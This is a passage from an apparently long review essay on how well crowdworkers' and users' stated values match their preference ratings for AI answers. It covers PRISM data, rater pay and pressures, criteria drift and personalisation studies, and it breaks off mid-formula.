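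This is encouraging evidence that people can state a concrete preference and act on it. The effect is modest, though, since most people who asked for brevity probably still rated longer answers higher, but by a smaller margin. Requests written in the same conversation as the ratings also showed no detectable link with how much length affected those ratings, which is odd if the requests expressed a stable taste. A single comment may be too little evidence of a person's taste. The search rules were also rough. About three-quarters of the comments they flagged were requests about length, but they missed roughly four in five such requests.

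### Why is the match so weak?

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations: people lack insight, researchers measure the wrong thing, averages create the appearance of a match, or people's priorities depend on the context. More than one could be true.

Poor measurement best explains the results for text features. Counting numbers and capitalised words is a crude way to measure factuality, because an answer full of invented dates would score well. The count was only weakly related to how factual participants thought an answer was, and cautious phrases were only weakly related to how safe they thought it was. Someone who prioritises factuality but doesn't reward numbers and capitalised words hasn't contradicted themselves.

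The same problem may affect *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), which asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, including how important they found 12 qualities such as original style, rich characters and a gripping plot. Each person then chose the text they preferred from each of 100 pairs of short literary texts. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy. Stated tastes contained some relevant information, but a model that used them along with many readers' choices did not necessarily beat one trained only on the reader's own choices. Chung and colleagues had cut each text to about 150 words, usually at random. Extracts that short don't have room for a gripping plot, so readers who love one couldn't easily show it through their choices.

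Other people's perceptions may have worked best partly because an average across many people is less noisy than a feature of one answer, so it could reveal a link that the text features obscured. But the seven averages for each model were also strongly correlated (0.92 on average), so models that people found helpful tended to seem factual and well written too. The apparent match might therefore reflect a general liking for good models.

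Two checks suggest that general quality can't explain the whole link. When the researchers removed each model's overall quality, the link fell to 0.29 but remained significant. They also mismatched the qualities, for example by testing whether people who prioritized one quality gave higher ratings to models that were strong on another. The average link disappeared, at −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of test. Some of the match is therefore specific to the quality people named, though this part is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

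There is also good evidence that what people reward depends on the context. In conversations about controversial subjects, participants gave more weight to length and less to how closely the answer's meaning resembled the message. For most text features, the weight varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. A single slider can't represent this variation. Someone who rates safety at 80 may want caution in an answer about medication and find it irritating in an answer about films, without contradicting that rating.

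Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, found something similar when they asked about values directly. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their values, then answered concrete questions and ranked the values that had guided each answer. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI model sorted the values people named into the questionnaire's ten categories, and its mistakes would have pushed the figure towards 50%.

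However, translation errors can't easily explain why rankings changed with the topic. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice, but for personal life choices they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity. Someone who ranks the values this way has a clear order for each topic but no single order to give in a questionnaire.

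Chen and colleagues' data can't settle whether people also lack insight, because a proper test needs a reliable estimate of each person's weights and PRISM has only about 21 rated opening answers per participant. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half at random, the weights from the two halves were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that with so few ratings, this would happen even if people differed in stable ways. By contrast, people's reported reasons for their choices were fairly consistent between halves, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76.

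Those reported reasons also closely followed how people rated the chosen answer. Someone who found an answer creative usually said that creativity had mattered in choosing it. These reports could be accurate, but participants moved both sets of sliders after the conversation, and the two sets of statements used nearly the same words. Participants may have inferred that they chose an answer for its creativity because they found it creative, much as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. The length effect doesn't prove a lack of insight either, because nobody asked participants how much length had mattered.

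### What people may be unable to say

Even people who understand their own preferences well might reward something that is hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts with real judgements of them, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for. They trained one model to predict the judgements directly from the texts. They also had AI systems search for the best written criteria, scored each text on those criteria, and trained a second model to predict the judgements from the scores. They took whatever only the first model could predict as an estimate of what the criteria missed.

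Written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the shared preference in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The unaccounted-for share tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement.

These percentages probably overstate what a crowdworker could say, because AI systems wrote the criteria after searching through large numbers of examples. A worker with a comment box has only their own experience and a minute or two to describe it. On the other hand, most of the judgements come from groups. Each voter may have had a clear reason that differed from everyone else's, which would make the combined result hard to describe even if every voter could easily explain their own vote. Spangher and colleagues claim to have ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but not to have shown that it consists of tacit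 knowledge.

### How often people give values as a reason

Yao and colleagues also looked at how often people mention values when they comment on AI answers. They used an AI model to sort the reasons in participants' comments on the PRISM conversations that were meant to involve values or controversial subjects. Agreement with the person's values was a reason for a preference in only 11.4% of the comments, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness, 29.5% for factuality and 17.4% for good writing. A comment could contain more than one reason.

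People didn't consistently mention values more often when two answers differed more in the values they expressed, as we would expect them to if values often decided these choices. Yao and colleagues divided the pairs of answers into four equal groups by how far apart their values were. From the most similar pairs to the most different, 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% of comments mentioned values. The share was lowest for the most similar pairs, as expected, but it fell across the other three groups as the difference grew.

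Yao and colleagues conclude that people's preferences between answers don't reliably show whether they agree with the values in those answers. That is reasonable, but 11.4% is probably too low as an estimate of how often values influenced a choice. In the comment box, PRISM asked participants what had been good, bad or missing in the whole conversation, not why they preferred one answer. When participants used sliders to rate how much it had mattered that an answer reflected their values, the average was 67 out of 100. People may also leave out a value because it seems obvious, as one worker interviewed by Arzberger and colleagues did. And someone who calls a balanced answer about abortion "helpful" may be praising its balance, which is partly a judgement about values.

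People can also reach the same conclusion from different values. In one pair of responses that Yao and colleagues collected, a participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared about whether information is accurate and can be checked, and the second about public safety and social order. Both would probably prefer an AI answer that supported holding the companies responsible, but they might disagree about an accurate report that risked causing a panic.

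## How do pay, instructions and social pressure limit what crowdworkers say?

Crowdworkers who know which value led them to a choice may still not report it. They may have only five minutes for the whole task, or expect a reviewer to mark an honest answer wrong. Researchers have described these pressures in detail using interviews and surveys, but have rarely measured how much the pressures change preference data.

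### Five minutes to read an essay

In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick argued that people settle for an answer that seems acceptable when a question demands more effort than they want to make. He called this satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. To answer well, people have to interpret the question, search their memory for relevant considerations, combine these into a judgement and fit the judgement to the available options. People who satisfice do some of this carelessly, or skip the searching and combining. Krosnick expected more satisficing when questions are difficult and when people are less able or less motivated to answer them.

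It is difficult to say which of two values should give way, and many AI raters have good reason to hurry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA (a union for workers at Google's parent company) and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The survey respondents' median pay was $15 an hour. About 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

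Some workers also said they received nothing for time beyond the limit. At $15 an hour, a five-minute task earns $1.25, so someone who takes ten minutes earns $7.50 an hour. One former worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, tasks expired after an hour, and anyone who hadn't finished lost that hour's pay.

The survey organisers found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to take part. Respondents included content moderators and search raters as well as people who judge AI answers. Still, more than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. If those tasks often involve conflicting values, more of the remaining judgements will come from people who found the conflict easy to resolve or didn't notice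 it.

Some AI training work pays far better. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance of $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. Higher pay gives people a reason to take care, but it also gives them more to lose by displeasing a client. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), which deals with crowdwork on harmful content, reports that some task designers worried extra pay would draw people into tasks they would otherwise avoid.

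The way developers pay may matter as much as the amount. A flat fee per item penalises careful workers, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends hourly rates based on how long tasks really take. It also cites evidence that strict viewing limits reduce performance and that long sessions without breaks make responses more variable. Unpredictable work encourages long sessions. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a worker called Katya, whose first project for the data company Mercor stopped after two days and never resumed. When Mercor offered her another, rating chatbot conversations on qualities such as tone, she started on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

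There is less evidence about how these pressures affect the judgements themselves. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who spent more time checking AI-generated annotations were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also changed more annotations that were already right. The extra time may not have caused the accuracy, since conscientious people may simply work more slowly. The task also had correct answers, which a conflict between honesty and kindness may not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) finds good evidence of psychological strain in content moderation and similar work, but little direct evidence about people who rank AI answers.

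The likely effect of hurrying depends on whether the worker already has a view. A worker who already dislikes flattery may miss it in a long answer, so the data won't reflect a value the worker holds. A worker who would have to form a view on the spot, as many people did with the hard kidney cases, has no time to do so. That worker may choose an answer for its length or tone instead, and the data will then record a preference the worker had not really formed.

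### Who decides which value comes first

Instructions can settle a conflict between values before a worker sees it. When OpenAI collected training data for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it told workers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed this order for the final evaluation. If a user asked how to lose ten kilos in a month, the same worker might prefer a detailed crash diet under the training instructions and a cautious answer under the evaluation instructions. Neither choice would reveal how the worker ranks these values.

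For its 2022 data, Anthropic let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This gave workers' interpretations more influence, but their choices don't show which interpretation each worker used. DeepMind instead asked workers about violations of specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). A worker can apply that rule correctly without having an opinion on whether AI models should give financial advice.

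Developers still impose priorities, such as the fixed safety boundary in the 2026 study of searchers' preferences. Other projects divide the work. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal, and other workers then reviewed them. Anyone who later grades answers against such a list mostly applies values that someone else chose.

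A guideline that doesn't mention values can still affect how much each one counts in the ratings. Google used to tell people rating its Gemini model to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, according to Android Authority. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, as AWU-CWA and TechEquity report. A rater who can't tell whether medical advice is correct can still tell whether it is polite. Politeness may therefore count for more than the rater thinks it should.

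Workers who are given a definition of a value can still interpret it differently. *Label from Somewhere*, by Arzberger and colleagues, defined fairness as treating people justly and without bias, and ensuring equal opportunities while recognising diverse needs. Their earlier paper contrasts the Aristotelian principle that like cases deserve like treatment with the view, associated with John Rawls, that the worst-off should do as well as possible. A worker could find support for either principle in the definition.

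The earlier paper also mentions the "tyranny of the crowd worker", the worry that annotators, or the people who write their guidelines, decide which principles an AI model follows. It matters which group decides, because if the guidelines already specify what to prefer, recruiting more diverse workers won't add many new values to the data.

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, examined 210 instruction documents for data workers in Venezuela and Argentina. One task asked workers to sort faces into racial categories drawn up in the United States, which made little sense to many of the Latin American workers. Another asked them to label whether images were racist. The researchers found a cartoon of figures wearing kippahs inside an oven, which they considered clearly antisemitic, but the instructions told workers not to count that kind of content as racist. A worker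 who thought the cartoon was racist but followed the instructions would have labeled it as not racist, and the data would not have shown the disagreement.

### Guessing the expected answer

Companies often check raters by mixing in questions with known answers, or by comparing each person's judgements with other people's. These checks are a sensible way to catch someone who clicks at random, but on questions about values they can also penalise someone who answers sincerely.

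Suppose a worker prefers a frank answer but expects 70% of colleagues to choose a kinder one. If the company checks each choice against that of one randomly selected colleague, the worker can expect a 30% chance of passing with the frank answer and a 70% chance with the kinder one. The worker may therefore choose the kinder answer while still preferring the frank one. High agreement among workers might then show only that they are good at predicting one another.

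Gonzalo, one of the Venezuelan workers whom Miceli and Posada interviewed, described this problem in a task on hateful speech. The instructions gave simple examples, but the real posts were harder to judge, and clients marked answers wrong if they didn't match the clients' own standards. He said clients wouldn't count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino reader would. Gonzalo had a clear view and could explain it, but he knew that answering that way would be marked wrong.

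Some instructions were contradictory. One document told workers that the client valued their individual opinion, then warned that anyone who gave low-quality responses would lose their access and their pay. Workers had to guess how far an opinion could differ before it counted as low quality.

Workers in the US survey faced similar uncertainty. Only 14% said the standards they had to meet were completely clear, and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. One former worker, who had been marked down by a reviewer without expertise in the subject, complained that the company treated subjective projects as objective. The worker also said managers preferred people to raise their average by doing more tasks rather than appeal. Workers who get this kind of feedback learn that their answer was wrong but not why, so they may start avoiding unusual judgements.

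OpenAI selected workers for InstructGPT by agreement, but Anthropic's 2022 team chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few for very poor work. The team hoped that a large and varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with more checks. Anthropic's approach protects sincere minority views better but lets in more careless answers. Developers could compromise by testing attention with factual questions and leaving value judgements out of the score.

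### What the client wants

Workers have more reason to guess what a client wants if they can't afford to lose the job. Miceli and Posada carried out 55 interviews between 2019 and 2021, 43 with data workers and the rest with managers and clients. Venezuelan platform workers typically earned about $20 a week, far more than the local minimum wage. Platforms set a minimum payout of between $5 and $12, so workers who were banned before reaching it lost what they had earned. One woman with diabetes paid for her insulin with this work and had no other income.

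Managers encouraged deference as well. At an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires, teams met before each project so that everyone would think about the data the same way. Most workers there said they would accept the client's interpretation if they were unsure about an instruction, because the client knew what the system was for. A Venezuelan platform told trainees to "think like a machine and not like a human."

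Workers can reasonably defer to the client when labeling a police car for a self-driving system, since the client knows which categories the system needs. The workers may have suppressed no opinion about the categories because they had none. But a worker who brings the same habit to a question about fairness may never form a view of their own. If asked for a reason, the worker could explain the client's rule fluently, and a developer might mistake the explanation for the worker's own well-considered value.

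Workers also help one another guess the expected answers. Members of online groups wrote Spanish guides to difficult tasks, including one on hate speech that promised tips for avoiding a ban. The guides were useful because many workers knew little English and the official instructions were often in English or badly translated. But labels from workers who follow the same guide aren't independent opinions, even when they agree closely.

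Most of this fieldwork concerned images, search results and content moderation rather than the training of AI assistants. Miceli and Posada also found many of the platform workers through online groups and personal introductions, so the sample may overrepresent people who shared advice. But some of the same conditions persist in newer work. According to 凤凰网, Katya's managers called the company whose model she was training only "the client". She had to install monitoring software and, like most of the workers in the article, asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation. Such workers may try just as hard to please the client while knowing even less about what it wants.

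### Answering for an audience

People also adjust their answers to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. A rater who enjoys a crude joke may mark it down because they think a decent person would. Kirk and colleagues suggested that a similar bias might explain why the priorities people stated in PRISM matched their later reports poorly.

The economist Timur Kuran coined the related term "preference falsification" in 1987 for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. The term covers professing a popular opinion one doesn't hold, but not merely keeping quiet about an unpopular one. A crowdworker alone at a computer faces less of this pressure than someone speaking at a public meeting. But the platform can link every answer to an account, and the people who read the answers may decide whether the worker gets more tasks.

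Survey researchers can estimate how many people hide a view with a list experiment. Half the participants see four statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I enjoy crude jokes about other nationalities". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people probably agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can compare this with the share who admit it when asked directly. The method can't show which individuals agree, so developers couldn't use it to correct anyone's ratings.

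People can also act differently when they know that an AI system will learn from their answers. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People who believed they were training an AI system rejected unfair offers more often than a control group did, even though this cost them money.

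In the first experiment, participants expected to play against the AI later, so they may have hoped to teach it to make better offers. Wouter Kool gave this explanation to TRIADS, the university programme that funded the research. But people in a second experiment also rejected unfair offers more often when they would never play against the AI themselves, so their own future earnings can't be the whole explanation.

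Treiman and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour when training AI doesn't necessarily match their ordinary preferences, but it may be just as good a guide to their values. Someone might accept $1 out of $10 because they need the dollar, but reject the same offer and give up the dollar when training an AI system, because they think it shouldn't learn to treat such offers as acceptable. The rejection could be more informative for a developer who wants to know how AI should behave, though it would mislead one who wants to predict what people will do with their own money.

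The participants' motives remain unclear because the researchers didn't ask about them. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the AI's future. A later study, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, tested this with a setup in which accepting unfair offers maximised both current and future rewards. Participants still rejected them, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition. The rejections are evidence against self-interest, but someone who had thought carefully and decided to stand up for fairness would also have rejected the offers.

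### Half an hour to explain a judgement

*Label from Somewhere* shows what workers can say when they get more time and detailed questions. Arzberger and colleagues paid 30 workers on Prolific £9 an hour for a task that took 32 minutes on average, with a range of 10 to 67 minutes. Participants first answered questions about their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the job and beauty advertisements described earlier, and labelled and explained the passages that mattered. The researchers invited all 30 to a one-hour interview, and five accepted.

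Many participants gave detailed reasons based on their own experience, but others, as in the earlier examples, still left their stance unstated or chose labels that didn't fit their explanations. So the extra time didn't remove the difficulty, and the researchers got only 60 fairness ratings from about 16 hours of work.

Some participants reacted to how a text made them feel rather than to whether it was fair. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman said the line made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. Either reaction could affect a fairness rating, and someone who saw only the rating couldn't tell that it had.

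The questions also made some people uncomfortable. One interviewee described feeling guilty when she had to think about the advantages of being white. Another was reluctant to share intimate information until she was assured that Prolific wouldn't pass on her data. A third became emotional about childhood memories, though he found it easier to type his answers alone at a computer. Someone in their position might have a clear reason for a judgement but prefer to give a less personal one.

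A few participants wrote almost nothing, including one whose whole explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a sign that participants deliberately withdrew, perhaps because the questions were too personal or because crowdwork rewards speed. That is plausible, but they quote no interviews with the people who gave these answers. Some may have misunderstood the task or had nothing more to say.

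Other workers changed their view during the task. One called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. The researchers see this as a benefit of reflection. However, "native language" was one of the labels offered, and earlier questions had drawn attention to identity and disadvantage. The task may have helped her apply a value she already held, or it may have suggested what the researchers hoped she would find.

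A control group could have helped separate the effect of the identity questions from the effect of time spent on the task. Workers in that group would have rated and explained the same texts for the same amount of time, without any questions about identity. If they had noticed the language requirement just as often, time alone would explain the change. Without that comparison, the study shows that people can produce richer explanations under these conditions, but not which part of the task produced them.

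### Reasons written by AI

A worker under pressure can now ask an AI model to write the explanation. NVIDIA forbade this in the preference study described at the start, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote a man who rated AI answers for Google as saying that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini rather than spend an hour on their own research.

In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. The figure is a poor guide to how many people now use AI to explain a value judgement, because the study covered only a few dozen workers, summarising is especially easy to hand over to a model, and both AI models and people's habits have changed a great deal since then. But it shows that crowdworkers began using language models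 for their tasks soon after ChatGPT appeared.

An explanation written with AI help can still be genuine. A Spanish speaker who thinks an answer is disrespectful might use an AI model to put the objection into good English, revealing a value that a language barrier had hidden. Another worker might paste in both answers, ask why the first is better, and get an equally polished paragraph about respect, whether or not respect influenced the choice. A developer can't tell from the finished text which happened. A record of what the worker typed before asking for help would be more informative, but it would add to the surveillance that many workers already face.

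### Asking again without the pressure

To find out whether pressure led a worker to hide a value or adopt one, researchers could remove the pressure and ask again. Gonzalo would presumably call the sentence about Latinos hateful if nobody were grading him, and would give the same reason each time. A worker who had only ever followed the guidelines would have no earlier view to return to, and might hesitate, give different answers on different days or keep applying the rule.

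Some evidence suggests that people carry a way of judging from one task into the next. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people who had trained an AI system continued to reject more unfair offers after the training ended. Some of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' participants kept judging by points earned when they moved to a different game. Both effects followed a short experiment, whereas a professional rater may apply the same company's priorities for months.

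Kuran describes a slower version of this process in whole societies. If people hide their objections to a policy for long enough, others stop hearing those objections and come to support the policy sincerely. Something similar could happen to a rater whose guidelines always put safety above helpfulness. In a later survey, that rater might honestly rank the two the same way, without knowing whether the ranking came from the job.

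## Is it easier for users to say what they value?

People who use an AI assistant for their own purposes have no reviewer to please and no company guidelines to learn. They also know things that a crowdworker has to guess. Someone who asks for help with a message to an estranged brother knows what the quarrel was about and will have to live with his reply, whereas a crowdworker comparing two drafts doesn't know the brother and loses nothing by picking the worse one.

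The crowdworker at least gets a question and two drafts to compare, while the user usually sees one draft and isn't asked what is wrong with it. To get something different, the user has to notice the problem, find words for it and take the trouble to type them.

### Few users give feedback

Most users ignore the feedback buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers using a coding assistant between March and May 2025. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations. The researchers think people lack the motivation to interrupt their work. They also had an AI model look for approval or annoyance in the developers' next messages, and it found one or the other in about 8% of turns, mostly annoyance. People using an assistant at home may behave differently.

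The few clicks that developers collect may also be unrepresentative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that users may be more likely to click when an answer was notably helpful or notably bad. A slightly too blunt answer probably gets no click.

Written feedback is a little more common but often vague. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier analysis that found feedback in about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations, including comments as short as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback: problems with common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Better wording wouldn't remove all of these. For example, a user who can't tell whether an answer is correct has nothing definite to report.

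Custom instructions let users state a wish once for all future conversations, but many people don't seem to use them. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 1,071 British and American users whether they had personalised an AI companion in a lasting way, for example through custom instructions or by creating their own chatbot. Only 213, or 20%, gave a clear yes, and 16 of these seemed to have misunderstood what customisation meant. The 20% is a rough guide at best, because the question was meant to select participants for a study, not to measure how common customisation is, and the word "companion" may have put off people who use an assistant only for work.

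Even enthusiasts find custom instructions hard to write. *Offscript* (2025) describes earlier research that identified ten recurring problems in custom instructions shared on Reddit. The problems were in how users explained what kind of information they wanted and how the assistant should present it.

### Asking for something you can't yet picture

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) describes three gaps that make requests hard to write. Suppose the user with the estranged brother wants a message that is warm but doesn't apologise. There is a capability gap if the user doesn't know that the assistant can vary warmth and apology separately. There is an instruction gap if the user knows this but lacks the words for the tone. There is an intentionality gap if the user doesn't know what a good version would look like, and so can't judge the draft. The intentionality gap is the most serious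 for anyone trying to learn about values, because a better vocabulary wouldn't close it.

Models have improved a lot since 2023 and now guess better at what people mean. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a central problem and notes that users leave out details the model needs. A better model can fill in those details with what most people would want, but it can't infer facts particular to one user, such as that they have already apologised to their brother three times.

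People often recognise a preference more easily than they recall it. *DimSteer* (2026) gives the example of a writer who doesn't know in advance that a message should be less deferential, but realises it once someone points out that deference can vary. Users are at a disadvantage here because they see only one answer. Given only a deferential draft, a user may just feel that something is wrong with it, whereas a crowdworker who also sees a blunt draft can hardly miss the difference.

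Assistants don't necessarily make up for this by showing people more options. In a shopping test described in *Beyond expert users* (2026), a simulated customer formed new preferences as the assistant showed items with features the customer hadn't considered. No model recovered more than 54% of the customer's preferences. The models often asked the customer to confirm known preferences, or described new items using only the features already discussed. Real shoppers can browse elsewhere and may volunteer more than a simulated one, so the exact percentage shouldn't be taken too seriously.

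### Criteria that appear after the answer

People often discover what they want from an answer when they see one that gets it wrong. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine experienced programmers used a tool that builds automatic checks on AI outputs. The model's task was to list the people, brands and other entities named in a set of tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the lists, but had to grade some lists to find out what their criteria were.

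Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, while others reinterpreted their existing ones. Two at first failed any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. Participants also discovered that a rule they had all accepted, "no hashtags", was ambiguous. When a tweet contained #Nike, one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. A third said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

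The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have lowered their standards after seeing what the model could manage, rather than discovered what they wanted. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. One participant also admitted giving bad grades to outputs that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so grades can stay consistent even after a criterion has changed.

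Later studies found similar changes in tasks where judgement matters more. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases by blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for children. Another participant, who was scoring essays, added a criterion for opening hooks after reading essays where the opening seemed to matter. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) found logical flaws in their own scoring rules by applying them to real writing.

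These cases may have different explanations. The first participant would presumably have agreed beforehand that age matters but hadn't thought of it. The second may have cared about opening hooks only because some of those essays had striking ones. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about criteria drift in general, after finding that some themes in people's criteria became less common once they had outputs to review. A concrete example can remind people of one consideration and distract them from another. Researchers could tell a lasting criterion from a passing reaction by showing the same person new outputs a week later, without a reminder, and checking whether they apply the criterion again.

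These studies used small groups, and none asked directly about moral values. But the same thing could easily happen with values. A user might write "always be completely honest with me" in their custom instructions, then ask about a parent's cancer treatment and get survival statistics they didn't want to see. The user still values honesty, but now knows that it doesn't require the assistant to volunteer everything. They couldn't have written that exception earlier because they had never needed it. This fits Fischhoff's view that people hold a few basic values and work out the details when they face a specific case.

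### The same people, two years later

If people keep discovering new criteria, they should find the instructions they wrote two years ago out of date. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by bringing back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study. Many had much more experience with AI by then, and the share who used it daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

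The researchers showed each person the "constitution" they had written in 2023 and asked whether it still represented their preferences. 92% agreed or strongly agreed, but 47% changed something when they could edit the text to reflect their current views. Their edits averaged 121 characters, about the length of a sentence. Some only corrected their spelling, but others added exceptions, made a rule depend on the topic, or replaced it. The researchers sorted the preferences in the texts into 20 themes, and only the wish for guidance tailored to the individual had become significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

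This is good evidence that people didn't abandon their general principles, but weaker evidence that they could state them reliably, because the researchers showed them the old text first. People in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they had never given, so they may be even readier to endorse ones they wrote. Asking participants to write a new constitution before seeing the old one would have been a harder test. It is also easy to keep agreeing that an assistant should be honest and polite. The edits that added exceptions are closer to what criteria drift would predict, because they kept the principle and clarified its limits.

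### Does it help to know the individual?

The returning participants also compared four models without knowing which was which. All were versions of Meta's open model Llama, and one used a written profile of the participant based on what they had said or done in 2023. Each participant discussed four subjects, talking to all four models at once.

| Model | What it had to go on | Chosen after the first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the standard model |
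|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No PRISM data | 22.0% | – |
| Pooled tuning | All participants' ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Personal tuning | All participants' ratings, plus a short numerical code learned from the person's own | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Written profile | A description of the person, added to the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Training on everyone's ratings made the model more popular, and adding each person's own ratings helped only slightly more. The gap between the two tuned models was about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and it wasn't statistically significant when participants ranked the models. People may want mostly the same things from an assistant, but PRISM also has few ratings per person, so the personal code had little data to learn from. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that if people returned to the subjects they had discussed in 2023, the pooled model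 may already have learned what they liked on those subjects.

The poor result for written profiles doesn't show that putting a person's values into words is useless. For half the participants in this condition, the profile contained only demographic facts such as age and employment. For the other half, it also drew on their stated preferences and past conversations, and they rated the model higher, at 59 on average against 52. The models with written profiles also gave the shortest answers, and participants strongly favoured longer ones. After adjustment for length, these models were no longer significantly less likely to be chosen or ranked first than the standard one. Larger models might also make better use of a profile.

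Participants preferred methods that ask them what they want over methods that infer it, regardless of which worked best. They rated six ways of personalising an assistant for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. Learning from written instructions or from ratings of answers averaged 74 out of 100, and the four methods that don't require the user to say anything averaged 53. Tracking facial expressions or eye movements with a camera scored lowest, at about 36, and pulled that average down. Learning from past conversations scored about 64, so participants didn't object strongly to every alternative to being asked. They also liked the idea of written instructions, but writing them is much harder.

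### Which values does a request call for?

Even when an instruction is clear, the assistant must decide when it applies. Someone who has written "I care about the environment" may want this to affect advice about buying a car, but probably doesn't want it mentioned in an answer about French verbs. As the PRISM ratings showed, people's stated priorities only weakly match what they reward, and applying a priority where it doesn't belong would weaken the match further.

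AI models tend to apply more of what they know about a user than people think they should. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) paired new requests with facts and preferences, such as a liking for bullet points, that a model had extracted from real users' conversations. Three annotators and five AI models then judged whether the fact or preference in each of 3,969 pairs should affect the answer. Each annotator chose about 20% of them, while the models chose between 40% and 60%. In one case, a small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question, with the explanation that the answer could connect the facts to creative processes.

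The annotators were judging on behalf of users they didn't know, and those users hadn't made the requests. A user might have wanted more or fewer of their attributes taken into account. The instructions may also explain part of the gap, because they defined an attribute as relevant if it would affect the answer in any way. A model applying this definition literally could find some effect for almost any attribute. Even when Zhang and colleagues gave models only the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant, the annotators still judged 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones.

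Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried the same kind of selection with values. They took 152 value profiles from a survey of Americans, who had filled in a standard questionnaire covering 19 values. They also created 1,501 requests for advice in which values conflict. Such conflicts aren't confined to invented cases, since the researchers found them in about a quarter of the personal advice requests in a sample of real conversations. For each request, they scored every value like this:

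score = importance to the person × relevance to the request

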